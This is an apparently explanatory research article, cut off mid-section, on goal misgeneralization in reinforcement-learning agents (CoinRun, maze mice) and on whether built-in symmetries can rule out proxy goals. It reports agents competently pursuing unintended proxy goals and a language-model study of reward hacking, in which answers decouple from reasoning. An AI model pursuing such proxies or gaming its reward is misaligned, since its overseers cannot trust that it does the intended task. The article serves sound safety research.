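# Can built-in symmetries and invariances prevent goal misgeneralization?

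## How an agent learns the wrong goal, and what a symmetry is

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random spot. The agent still dodged and jumped capably, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

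The reward in this experiment was correct. The agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same points, and the agent learned something like the second. One proposed remedy uses knowledge about the goal that the designers have but the training data lack, in this case that a coin earns the same reward wherever it is. If the designers could make the model treat differences like the coin's position as irrelevant, by building a symmetry into it or training one in, the agent might not learn the wrong goal.

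### Reward, policy and the two goals

Reinforcement learning, the method used to train the CoinRun agent, works by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In CoinRun the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels of the screen and outputs a probability for each possible move. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels (individual instances of a game) are randomly generated. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

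The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, and what the training reward correctly rewards. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns about the same reward in training and comes apart from the intended goal elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made this exact by treating both goals as reward functions and sorting levels by whether they tell the two apart. Write V_R(π; θ) for the total reward that policy π can expect in level θ under the intended goal, and V_P(π; θ) for the same quantity under the proxy (both discount later rewards a little). The level fails to distinguish the goals if

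argmax V_P(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_R(π; θ),

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy in that level is also best for the intended goal. Their illustration is a mouse in a maze with cheese in the corner. A mouse heading for the corner and a mouse heading for the cheese take the same path, so the reward cannot count against either. Move the cheese, and the level starts to carry information about which goal is meant.

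The CoinRun training set had, in effect, no levels that carried this information. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a stricter, two-sided definition for such cases, calling a training environment ambiguous between two goals when both have exactly the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. An agent trained in such an environment may optimize the unintended goal on new distributions, but the definition doesn't predict whether it will.

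### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues require two things. The agent must earn little reward out of distribution, that is, on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and its behaviour there must still be goal-directed. Anyone can measure the reward. For goal-directedness they borrowed a formal test that compares two explanations of a recorded path τ through the environment. Either τ came from an agent that was optimizing some reward function R, or it came from a "device", a fixed rule d that was not optimizing anything:

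p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The weights η measure how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it produces.

They tried the test on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading straight to the goal's former location. For a path that wandered mostly at random because its start was unfamiliar, the probability was 0.067. The definition therefore sorts these cases as intended, at least in a toy environment. In an environment as large as CoinRun, nobody can compute these sums, and even choosing a prior over goals is hard. Researchers instead watch what the agent does and ask whether a simple proxy explains it.

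The requirement that behaviour be goal-directed excludes plain incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave the phenomenon its name, illustrates the difference between incompetence and goal misgeneralization with a single agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and during training a partner bot often walked the correct route. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down at test time, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they left the view alone and replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated skilfully but followed the bot and kept incurring penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random,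 although it could see its own negative rewards.

Shah and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization more broadly, without assuming reinforcement learning. In the new setting, the model must be able to do the intended task, fail to do it, and behave in a way that fits some other goal. They take "able" to mean that a little extra tuning would bring the ability out. This definition does not require the model to represent a goal or to want anything. In the CoinRun case too, "pursues" is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour.

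A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization, though the results can look alike from outside. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate routes to a misaligned system: developers may give the system an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or the system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. The agent's score on its training reward distinguishes the two. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores well on it, while the CoinRun agent earns zero when it runs to the wall without the coin, so rewriting the reward function would not have helped.

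### Why the agent learns one goal and not the other

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it memorises action sequences and fails when something changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it at test.

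These conditions are easy to meet, because nearly any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But an agent can meet both and still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal, or when it brings reward more often.

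In one experiment, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the top right corner. This is presumably because a fixed location is simpler to learn than what cheese looks like, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

In another, called keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Collecting keys was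 an imperfect proxy for the reward even in training, but it was a useful step towards the reward and happened more often.

A second maze experiment gives the clearest example of inductive bias. The agent trained on mazes with a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so position could not serve as a proxy. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the path to the gem went through the line). Training had not distinguished between colour and shape as the goal. Whether the agent's preference is an error depends on what the designers intended, and they might well have meant "yellow things". The preference for colour also isn't universal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to outweigh colour in their own mazes.

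More recent work shows the same dependence in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment similar to CoinRun with school math word problems. They turned the problems into multiple-choice questions, trained models by reinforcement learning with the correct answer always at option A, and tested them with the options shuffled. Training rewarded only correct answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A on 99% of test questions and got 26% right, about what guessing would yield. The same model scored 67% when it was trained on the same questions with the options shuffled.

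The biased model could still solve some of the problems. On 29% of the test questions, its written reasoning reached the correct number, but it then picked a wrong option, usually A. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same biased training, while Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, dropped to 31%. Because the questions and the reward were the same, the difference must come from the models, and size alone does not predict it.

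It can be hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned, and the effect of a built-in symmetry can depend on which one it is. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to scenes at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was in view. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. A mirror image reverses left and right but still shows a wall, so building mirror symmetry into the network would affect the two proxies differently.

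The researchers estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The real agent missed it somewhat less often, so the coin seems to have had some influence on its behavior. Adding even a few levels with randomly placed coins to the training set greatly strengthened that influence.

### Symmetry, orbit, invariance, equivariance

In mathematics, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property of an object unchanged. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is shifted a little to the left, so shifts are symmetries of the task "name the animal". Whether a transformation is a symmetry depends on the property in question. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook on networks with built-in symmetry, gives the example of flipping an image. A tissue sample may lie either way up under the microscope, so flipping its image changes nothing of medical interest,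 but flipping a road sign can change its meaning.

Symmetries form groups. A symmetry group is a set of transformations in which doing one after another gives a transformation also in the set, doing nothing counts as a member, and every member is undone by some member. The usual first example, which *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) also uses, is the group of quarter-turns of a square, {0°, 90°, 180°, 270°}. Two 90° turns make a 180° turn, and a 270° turn undoes a 90° turn.

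Write g·x for the result of applying a transformation g from the group G to an input x. The orbit of x collects all the versions of x that the group can produce:

Orb(x) = { g·x : g ∈ G }

The orbit of the Mona Lisa under quarter-turns is four pictures, one upright, one upside down and two on their sides. The orbit of a maze is the same maze in four orientations, with the cheese rotated along with it.

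A function f is invariant under the group if its output is the same everywhere on an orbit:

f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in G and every x

The animal classifier should be invariant to shifts. It gives "cat" for the photograph and "cat" for the shifted photograph.

A function is equivariant if its output changes in step with its input:

f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g in G and every x

Suppose the task is to mark which pixels belong to the cat. When the photograph shifts, the marked region should shift by the same amount, so this function should be equivariant. g can act differently on the two sides of the equation, because it acts on inputs on the left and on outputs on the right. If g leaves the outputs unchanged, equivariance reduces to invariance.

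Agents mostly need equivariance. Mirror a CoinRun level, so that the character starts on the right and the coin lies to the left, and a good policy must mirror its moves too, pressing "left" where it pressed "right" and jumping where it jumped. A policy that was merely invariant would press the same buttons as before and run the wrong way. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, use the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart: a pole tipping right calls for the mirror image of whatever saves a pole tipping left. For a policy π, which gives the probability of action a in state s, the condition is

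π(g·a | g·s) = π(a | s)

The value of a situation, by contrast, should be invariant. A mirrored level with a mirrored coin is worth the same 10 points.

All this assumes that the task itself has the symmetry. For an agent, this means that when the state and action are both transformed, the reward must stay the same and the next state must be transformed in the same way. Mirroring a CoinRun level left to right meets both conditions. Turning it upside down meets only the first, because the coin would be worth the same but jumping would no longer work as it did.

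### The hope

Designers can give a model an invariance or equivariance in three ways. They can build it into the architecture, as in a convolutional network, which handles shifts by applying the same small filter at every position in an image. They can teach it by data augmentation, adding transformed copies of the training examples so that the model learns to treat the copies and the originals alike. Or they can change the training objective to favour relations that stay stable across several training environments. Designers expect spurious features, which predict the right answer in the training data but not in general, to vary between environments, so the model should learn not to rely on them. This third method does not require designers to specify the transformation in advance.

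The idea of using these tools against goal misgeneralization dates to the 2022 experiments. Langosco and colleagues remarked, in a single sentence of their related work discussion, that learning invariant predictors across diverse training environments might help a model find the true cause of its reward. They did not test this. Shah and colleagues hoped, more generally, that a better understanding of inductive biases would let researchers shift them towards the intended goal. Much of the appeal of a symmetry is that it is about the most explicit inductive bias one can impose.

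The hope is that if the intended goal doesn't depend on some feature of the input, designers can make the model ignore that feature too. The model then can't learn a proxy that relies on the feature, however well it predicted reward in training. This argument is strong in the case of the mouse and the cheese. Suppose the policy is equivariant under quarter-turns and heads for the top right corner in some maze. If the maze is rotated 90° clockwise, the policy must head for the bottom right. Such a network therefore can't have the goal "always go to the top right", whatever its training data looked like.

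The example of the agent that followed its partner is less encouraging. Invariance to an upside-down view would have fixed the version that got stuck, because the agent would have acted exactly as it did with the view upright. With an anti-expert as its partner, it would therefore have followed the anti-expert. Flipping the view does not change whether the partner is a good guide, so this invariance would have restored the agent's competence without changing its goal.

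## When a symmetry can rule out a proxy goal

Building quarter-turn symmetry into a network stops the mouse from having the goal "go to the top right", but building in invariance to upside-down views does not stop an agent from following its partner. An argument from four premises explains the difference. Its main steps are proved in the literature on symmetric reinforcement learning, but those proofs concern an agent's performance rather than the goal it has learned. The conclusion about goals is derived from that literature but is not a theorem in it.

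### The argument

Take a set of training levels, an intended goal R, a proxy goal P and a symmetry group G. The premises are:

1. The game and the intended goal share the symmetry.
2. The proxy lacks it.
3. The policy obeys the symmetry exactly, meaning that it is equivariant under G.
4. The policy is optimal for the intended goal in every training level.

Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, write the first premise as two equations, one for the reward r and one for the probability p of the next state s′:

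r(g·s, g·a) = r(s, a)

p(g·s′ | g·s, g·a) = p(s′ | s, a)

The transformed levels would have to work the same way as the originals if someone built them, but the game never has to generate them. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) shows that where obstacles break the symmetry, an equivariant agent makes errors that spread beyond the obstacles.

Now take a training level θ and its transformed copy g·θ, in which the start position has moved along with everything else. Suppose the policy follows some path through θ with a certain probability. It follows the transformed path through g·θ with the same probability, because it chooses each transformed action just as often and the game responds in the same way. The rewards along the two paths are equal too. Averaging over all paths gives

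V_R(π; g·θ) = V_R(π; θ)

Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* that equivariant policies have invariant value functions, so an equivariant policy earns the same total reward in a level θ and its transformed copy g·θ. The highest achievable total is also the same in both levels, because any policy for θ has a transformed version that earns as much in g·θ. An equivariant agent that is optimal on its training levels is therefore optimal on every transformed copy of them, including copies it has never seen.

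The argument still holds when training only gets near the optimum, as real training does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a policy's regret in a level as the best achievable total reward minus the total the policy earns. Both totals are the same in a level and its copy, so the regret is too. An agent that falls one point short on average in training will therefore do the same in the copies.

The closest published result to this argument is about prediction. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves that a suitably equivariant model of an environment's dynamics has exactly the same prediction error in every orientation, however narrow the range of orientations it trained on. In a test with 3D point clouds, an ordinary network's error was about 17 times as large on the worst unseen orientations as on those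 it had trained on. The equivariant network's error did not change, but it was mediocre, at 0.43 on a scale where 1 is the error from always predicting no change. Wang concludes that having the same error in every orientation extends a model's competence to new orientations but does not create that competence. The same applies to goals, because an equivariant agent carries its training behaviour over to symmetric copies of its training situations, whether or not it behaves that way for the right reason.

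This argument assumes that the network obeys the symmetry exactly. Wang's networks, which have the symmetry built into their architecture, deviated from it by only about one part in a million after training. A network trained on added transformed examples instead may be only approximately invariant, or invariant only on data like its training data, as Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*.

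### Which proxies survive

Suppose the agent is really pursuing the proxy. Then its policy is optimal for P in every level, transformed copies included. By the argument above, it is also optimal for R on all the copies of its training levels. So a proxy can survive, in the sense that an agent could satisfy every premise about its training and architecture and still have that proxy as its goal, only if

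argmax V_P(·; g·θ) ∩ argmax V_R(·; g·θ) ≠ ∅ for every training level θ and every g in G.

A symmetry rules out a proxy goal if, on some transformed copy of a training level, no policy is best for both the proxy and the intended goal.

The criterion has two limits. First, it cannot rule out a proxy that shares the symmetry and fits the training levels. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that any problem with symmetric dynamics and a symmetric reward has an equivariant optimal policy. This also holds when the reward is for the proxy, so some equivariant policy pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere. If the training levels don't distinguish the two goals, that policy is also optimal for the intended goal in those levels and therefore in all their symmetric copies, so neither the architecture nor the reward rules it out. Under upside-down flips of the view, "follow the partner"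 is a proxy of this kind.

Second, equivariance leaves the agent's behaviour open in levels that are not copies of any training level. Mazouz and colleagues describe a symmetric problem by its quotient, a smaller problem in which each orbit becomes a single state. An optimal policy for the quotient extends to an optimal policy for the original, and a bad policy extends in the same way. If we choose any behaviour for an orbit that training never visited and copy it to every member of the orbit with the appropriate transformation, the whole policy is still exactly equivariant. The one small restriction is that when some transformations leave a state unchanged (its stabilizer), the policy must give equal probability to actions that those transformations map to each other. A mouse in a perfectly mirror-symmetric position, for example, must go left as often as right.

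"Open" here means open as far as the symmetry is concerned. Networks also tend to behave similarly on similar inputs, which can fill small gaps between orbits. In an example that Weltevrede and colleagues use, a robot arm must reach a target. It trains with its shoulder at four points around the target, 90° apart, and at test the shoulder may be anywhere on the circle. For an idealised average over infinitely many, infinitely wide networks trained on all the quarter-turned copies, they cite a bound on how much the output can change under an arbitrary rotation:

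|f(x) − f(g·x)| ≤ κ·C(x)

κ is the largest distance from any rotation to the nearest one in the training group. It shrinks if the group contains 45° turns as well. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) uses the same setting and assumes that the agent is optimal in training, so that any shortfall at test measures generalization alone. But smoothness across angles does not help with cheese in the middle of a maze. Rotation about the centre, by any angle, leaves the cheese as far from the centre as it was.

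### The maze

In the mouse-and-cheese experiment, the premises about the game hold for quarter-turns, at least if we treat the maze as a plain grid. The maze has no gravity, its walls block movement the same way in every direction, and the cheese is worth the same wherever it lies. When the maze turns 90° clockwise, the move "up" becomes "right".

The start position matters, and here it is fixed. The mouse begins in the bottom left corner, diagonally opposite the training location of the cheese. One training maze therefore has these four versions:

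| Clockwise turn | Mouse starts | Cheese | "Go to the top right" finds the cheese | "Go to the corner opposite the start" finds the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | bottom left | top right | yes | yes |
| 90° | top left | bottom right | no | yes |
| 180° | top right | bottom left | no | yes |
| 270° | bottom right | top left | no | yes |

Training an equivariant mouse with cheese in one corner counts as training it with cheese in all four. This rules out the proxy goal "go to the top right", which fails in three of the four versions, but not "go to the corner opposite the start", which works in all of them.

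Quarter-turn equivariance excludes the proxy goal as stated, but does not by itself exclude the observed failure. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese at test time, the mouse still started in the bottom left, so the opposite corner was still the top right. An equivariant mouse that had learned the surviving proxy, going to the corner opposite the start, would ignore the cheese and go to the top right, just as the original did. No test maze with the cheese elsewhere is a rotated copy of a training maze, because any turn that brings the cheese to the top right moves the start out of the bottom left.

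Randomising the start could change that, because the corner opposite it would no longer always hold the cheese. The agent's lack of memory could too. Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which choose each move using only the current screen. Unless the screen marks the starting point, such a network cannot determine where the mouse started once it has moved.

Suppose this network is equivariant and ignores the cheese. Rotating a maze by 180 degrees gives another maze that is equally likely to appear in training, because Kruskal's algorithm, which builds the game's mazes, favours no direction. In both mazes, the mouse must get from the bottom left to the top right. The algorithm leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so the route through the rotated maze is the original route walked backwards. Relative to the walls, the mouse must therefore move in opposite directions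 along this route in the two mazes. But an equivariant network that sees only the walls and the mouse has to make the same move relative to the walls in both, so it fails in at least one.

To succeed in training, then, the network must use the cheese's position or something else that shows which way is up. If it uses the cheese's position and has learned to reach the cheese from every square, not just those along the usual route, it will also reach cheese in any of the other corners, so the symmetry removes the observed failure for those corners.

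In practice, a rotation-equivariant network can still learn to go to the top right if something else in the image shows which way is up. Suppose the game always draws the mouse upright. Rotating the whole image then lays the mouse on its side, so the network can tell a rotated maze from an unrotated one. The rule "go to the corner that is up and to the right relative to the drawing of the mouse" is perfectly equivariant, since the drawing rotates with the maze. The mouse is upright in every test maze, so the rule leads to the top right. To prevent this, designers would have to define the rotation as one that turns the maze's layout but leaves the drawings upright.

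Even without the loophole, a policy can use the cheese's position without pursuing the cheese. "Go to the corner nearest the cheese" is equivariant and earns full reward in all four versions. It fails only when the cheese is away from the corners, and no training orbit contains such a maze. The size of this gap depends on how varied the training was. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a mouse from the same experiments that was trained with cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 block of squares. On the full 25-by-25 grid, the four turned copies of that block cover 100 of 625 squares, or 16%. When the cheese is on the other 84%, quarter-turn symmetry adds no constraint from training.

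Mini and colleagues also found that this mouse had no single proxy. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a junction between the cheese and the top right corner, it went to the cheese about 71% of the time. They could predict its choice with 82% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, the walking distance between the same two points, and the distance from the cheese to the top right corner. Rotating the maze leaves the first two unchanged. A mouse that goes for the cheese when it is close, and otherwise for the corner opposite its start, would therefore also pass the survival criterion. Designers who check only for simple proxies like "top right" could miss mixed ones.

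### CoinRun

The natural symmetry in CoinRun is left–right reflection. An agent that is equivariant to this reflection and optimal in the original levels must also be optimal in the mirrored ones.

Mirroring the levels rules out "move right", because the character starts on the right in a mirrored level and the proxy would keep it there. It also rules out another possible proxy that Langosco and colleagues mention, heading for a tall, left-facing wall, because the wall beside the coin faces right after mirroring. But it doesn't rule out the similar proxies "move away from the start" and "go to the end wall", which lead to the coin in both versions.

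In the actual test levels, the character still starts on the left and the end wall is on the right. Moving away from the start therefore means moving right, so an agent pursuing either remaining proxy can go past the coin. As in the maze, the symmetry changes what the agent would do in untested levels.

Any policy for the original levels, however bad its goal, can be extended to the mirrored levels by mirroring the way it plays the originals. The extended policy is exactly equivariant and behaves the same as the old one on every original level. This construction fails only if the original levels already include mirror-image pairs on which the old policy is inconsistent, and there are no such pairs when every level starts on the left. A symmetry can therefore change an agent's behaviour in the levels it will meet only if some of those levels, or some of the screens it sees along the way, are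 transformed copies of one another.

Two training screens can be mirror images even when no two whole levels are. Suppose one screen shows only ground and crates from the middle of a level, and its mirror image also appears in training. An equivariant agent can't follow the rule "go right" on both screens. But with the coin out of view, the agent needs some way to know which direction to go, whatever its goal is. If the character faces the way it is moving, "keep going the way the character faces" is an equivariant rule, and it reproduces the old failure. If nothing on the screen indicates a direction, a mirror-symmetric agent without memory has to go left as often as right on average over the pair, so it can't be optimal in training, which the argument assumes it is. The agent would be less competent and wouldn't necessarily have a better goal.

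Mirror symmetry does not rule out the critic's proxy, the end wall. An invariant value estimate can rate an end wall and its mirror image equally highly without taking the coin into account.

### Ambiguous training environments

The survival criterion is related to an impossibility result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The result concerns what the paper calls goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals share all their optimal policies in training. The paper adds the condition that the proxy substantially diverges from the intended goal, meaning that on some distribution, every policy that is best for the proxy is very poor for the intended goal.

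If both conditions hold and a training strategy can output any agent that is optimal in training, it can output one that misgeneralizes its goal. To see why, consider an agent that is optimal for the proxy everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal on the training distributions, so training can output it. But it does badly on the intended goal somewhere else because of the divergence.

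The theorem depends on the phrase "any agent that is optimal in training". The paper calls a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Its example of a strategy that is not indifferent is one that continues until the agent reaches some level of capability. This separates a capable agent from an incapable one, but not two capable agents with different goals. A symmetric architecture can separate those two. Training with one cannot produce the mouse that goes to the top right in every orientation, so the theorem does not apply to that proxy.

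The same proof still works for every substantially divergent proxy that has an equivariant optimal policy, if we replace "any agent that is optimal in training" with "any equivariant agent that is optimal in training". One such proxy is "go to the corner opposite the start", for an agent that can tell where it started. An equivariant agent trains, in effect, on its training levels and all their transformed copies, so ambiguity on this larger set matters more to the designers than ambiguity on the original levels. Adding the copies removes the ambiguity between "top right" and "cheese", but not between "opposite the start" and "cheese".

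### Invariance to changes in the reward

Research on reward functions also uses the word "invariance", and there it means something else. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how far one can change a reward function without changing the behaviour that is optimal under it. The best-known such change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode, and set

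R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If Φ is minus the number of steps to the cheese, the new reward pays the mouse for each step closer and charges it for each step away. Over a whole episode, the extra terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the mouse started and not on what it did. Every policy's total from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

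Potential shaping is a special case. Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes that preserve optimal behaviour in a given environment. Choose any function Ψ to serve as the new value of each state, then set the rewards so that the old optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short:

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γ·Ψ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality only for actions that were optimal under R₁.

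They prove that the optimal policies determine the reward exactly up to changes of this kind. In a finite environment, two goals are therefore ambiguous exactly when such a change turns one into the other.

Invariance has the same formal definition in the work of Skalse and colleagues as it does for a network, but the input is a reward function rather than a maze. They change the goal while the environment stays fixed, whereas designers of a symmetric network turn the maze and keep the goal fixed. Designers can choose to build invariance into a network, and a larger symmetry group leaves fewer goals for the agent to have learned. The invariance of behaviour to changes in the reward function is a mathematical fact about the environment, and the more of it there is, the more goals fit the same behaviour.

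Much of this second kind is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes how an agent should act. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from Amin and Singh's work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Representational unidentifiability is when the rewards are equivalent in every situation, as with doubling. Experimental unidentifiability is when the rewards make different behaviour optimal in some situation the agent has not met. Goal misgeneralization can arise from the experimental kind.

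In the maze example, we can treat all possible mazes as one large environment in which the mouse starts only in mazes with cheese at the top right. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the top right" then give identical rewards for everything the mouse can do, and differ only in mazes it cannot reach from its training starts. Skalse and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of the total reward for every possible episode places no constraint on the rewards for such unreachable events.

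A change in the environment's rules can expose the same kind of gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward learned under one set of dynamics is determined only up to certain changes that make no difference there, it can assign any expected value to actions whose effects differ under new dynamics. For example, before the wall in CoinRun was made permeable, no training episode could include passing through it, so goals that differed only in how they valued passing through it were equivalent in training. Mirror symmetry would not have helped, because it relates a solid wall on the right to a solid wall on the left, never to a permeable one.

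Suppose designers use potential shaping to give the mouse a little extra reward for moving up and to the right. The reward no longer has quarter-turn symmetry, since turning the maze changes the extra reward. The optimal behaviour is still symmetric, because shaping does not affect which policies are best. The argument therefore requires only the optimal behaviour to be symmetric, and a symmetric reward is sufficient for this but not necessary. Likewise, a proxy whose formula looks asymmetric may still have symmetric optimal behaviour, in which case the symmetry will not rule it out.

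## Equivariant networks and the training data they save

A symmetry can rule out a proxy goal only if the network has that symmetry, and the most reliable way to ensure this is to build it into the architecture. Researchers developed such architectures mostly to learn tasks from fewer examples, not to influence which goals a network learns, and nearly all the evidence is about how much training data they save.

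### From convolution to group convolution

An ordinary convolutional network applies a filter, which is a small grid of numbers, to every patch of an image. At each patch, it multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new image, called a feature map. Because the filter is the same everywhere, moving a cat ten pixels to the left moves the pattern it produces in the feature map ten pixels to the left, except near the edges.

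Rotation breaks this pattern. A 2-by-2 filter with 1, 1 in the top row and −1, −1 in the bottom row responds to bright areas above dark ones. On a patch with 1, 1 above 0, 0, its response is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. If the patch is rotated 90° clockwise, the bright side is on the right and the response falls to 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. To detect vertical edges, the network would have to learn another filter from examples of them.

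Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, removed this need by applying every filter in all four orientations. The network in the example still learns only four numbers, but it makes four filters out of them:

| Filter turned clockwise by | Response to the patch | Response to the patch turned 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 2 |
| 180° | −2 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −2 |

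Both columns hold the same numbers, but in the right-hand column they have moved down one place, with the last going to the top. The output has changed in step with the input, which is what equivariance requires. In a full-sized image, the positions of the responses rotate as well. The general formula for an image f and a filter ψ is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y)

where y runs over the pixels. If g can only be a shift, this is ordinary convolution. If g can be any combination of shifts and quarter-turns, it is group convolution.

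The first layer outputs four values at each position, one per orientation, so each later filter needs four sheets of weights. To rotate such a filter by 90 degrees, the network rotates each sheet and cycles the order of the sheets by one place. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) explains that the feature channels come in groups of four, or of eight if the symmetry includes mirror images. The usual step between layers, such as replacing negative values with zero, applies the same rule to every number and so preserves the symmetry, which lets designers stack as many layers as they like. To get an invariant answer, they pool at the end, for example by taking the largest of the four responses, which is 2 in both columns of the table.

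Pooling earlier would discard too much information. Cohen and Welling point out that a network can't detect whether features are in the right arrangement if the features themselves are invariant. It might then classify a face with its mouth turned sideways as a normal face.

The benefit showed up on rotated MNIST, a set of rotated handwritten digits with 10,000 training images. Cohen and Welling's equivariant network had an error of 2.28%. *Learning Invariant Representations for Equivariant Neural Networks Using Orthogonal Moments* (2022) lists 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network and 3.50% for one also trained on transformed copies of the images.

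### Averaging over the group

There is a simpler method that needs no special layers. Run any network f on every transformed copy of the input and average the results:

f_G(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g·x)

Here |G| is the number of transformations in the group. Suppose a network that estimates a maze's value outputs 3, 7, 5 and 1 for the four orientations of one maze. The average is 4 whichever orientation the maze starts in, because the network evaluates the same four copies. For an output that should rotate with the input, such as a move, the network undoes each copy's rotation in the output before averaging.

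Averaging over a finite group G requires |G| runs of the network for every prediction. A continuous group, such as all rotations in three dimensions, has infinitely many members, so in practice researchers average over a random sample. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* that five to ten rotations gave a stable average for molecules.

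Equivariant networks are usually expected to need less data because they can learn from one example what other networks would need |G| examples to learn. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this with a toy problem in which a network classifies points on a disc divided like the petals of a flower. The pattern looks the same after a rotation by 1/n of a full turn, and n ranged from 1 to 12. Adly looked for the smallest training set on which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy, with and without averaging over the n rotations.

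If the theory is right, doubling n should double the averaging network's advantage. Adly's best estimate was that doubling n multiplied the advantage by about 2.4. But the more cautious of two uncertainty ranges included no effect, a repeat with finer steps in training-set size gave a result in the opposite direction, and Adly chose the measure after seeing the data. The exact factor is therefore poorly tested, even in a problem built to show it. There is stronger evidence that an ordinary network trained on rotated copies matched the symmetric one exactly if it also averaged over rotations at test time. The symmetric network saved only data, because processing every example n times took roughly as much extra computation as the smaller training set saved.

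### Symmetric decision problems

The reason why an agent's value estimates should be invariant and its policy equivariant lies in the optimal action-value function, Q*(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays perfectly afterwards. It is the only solution of the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

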